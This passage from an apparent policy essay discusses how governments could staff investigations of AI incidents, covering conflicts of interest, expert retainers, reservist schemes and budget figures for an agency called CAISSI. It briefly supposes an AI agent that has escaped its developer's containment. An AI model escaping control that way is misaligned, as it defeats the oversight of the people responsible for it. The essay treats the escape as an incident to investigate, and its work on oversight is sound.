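None of the four should decide whether to fine A or when its model may return. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same principle with the phrase "evidence, not verdicts". Dev might be fair, but he would be ruling on a company whose cooperation he needs, and the public cannot vote him out.

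Some researchers would give outsiders a narrower role. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates producing facts from analysing them, and predicts that outsiders will produce only a small share of the facts and companies the rest. This would save scarce experts a lot of work, but the important facts BP supplied about its own leak were misleading. Outsiders should therefore at least produce the facts on which the company's liability depends. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to choosing who designs AI tests, weighing each candidate's conflicts of interest against its information and skills.

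The tasks will overlap. An engineer trying to contain an agent may discover why it escaped, and a team of six cannot assign different people to each task. If a government has only two independent experts, it should put one on measurement and the other on finding the cause, and let A's staff do the containment and repair under supervision.

### Keeping experts on standby

A government could recruit these people before it needs them. The simplest method is a retainer, a regular fee for being available at short notice. Paying 20 experts $50,000 a year each would cost CAISSI $1 million, a tenth of its current budget. Calling up ten of them for two weeks at $5,000 a day each would cost another $700,000.

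The agency would probably have to use contracts to pay that much, because the usual limit for appointed consultants is roughly $750 a day. Section 208 does not normally cover contractors, so each contract should require the expert to disclose her interests, stay out of cases involving companies she holds shares in, and not trade on what she learns. An expert who wants the government to renew her retainer may avoid findings that ministers dislike, so a fixed term of several years would be better than annual renewal.

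The EU already pays for something similar in cybersecurity. In 2025 it committed €36 million over three years to a reserve of private companies that help governments after major attacks. If governments don't need the companies for an attack, they can use the time for training and testing instead. Between crises, an AI reserve could practise on old incidents and learn each developer's log formats.

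Governments can also hire reservists as occasional employees. The US National Disaster Medical System does this with doctors and nurses, whom it appoints in advance and calls up after hurricanes. Their regular employers generally have to take them back afterwards, under the same law that protects military reservists. Such a law would reassure Dev, and Ben too if he had a new job. Ana would still be unsuitable for investigating A, but she could serve when another company's model failed, unless her shares in A created a conflict there too.

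Officials could complete security clearances, which can take months, and settle questions about shareholdings and confidentiality when each person joined. They would need a broad mix of people, because they could not know which developer would fail. If half of the 20 reservists had ties to A, only ten would be free to investigate it. A reserve of only former developer staff might be fast and skilled but overlook the same problems, so some places should go to security investigators, university researchers and accident investigators from other industries.

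Higher pay for permanent staff would help with both skill and employment ties, since fewer of them would need to think about their next job. But hiring 30 more specialists at a total cost of $400,000 each per year would take $12 million annually, more than CAISSI's whole budget. They would still earn far less than many developers pay, though Britain's institute has shown that a government can attract some specialists without matching those salaries. An agency that could see any developer's records after an incident would also offer them work that no single company could.
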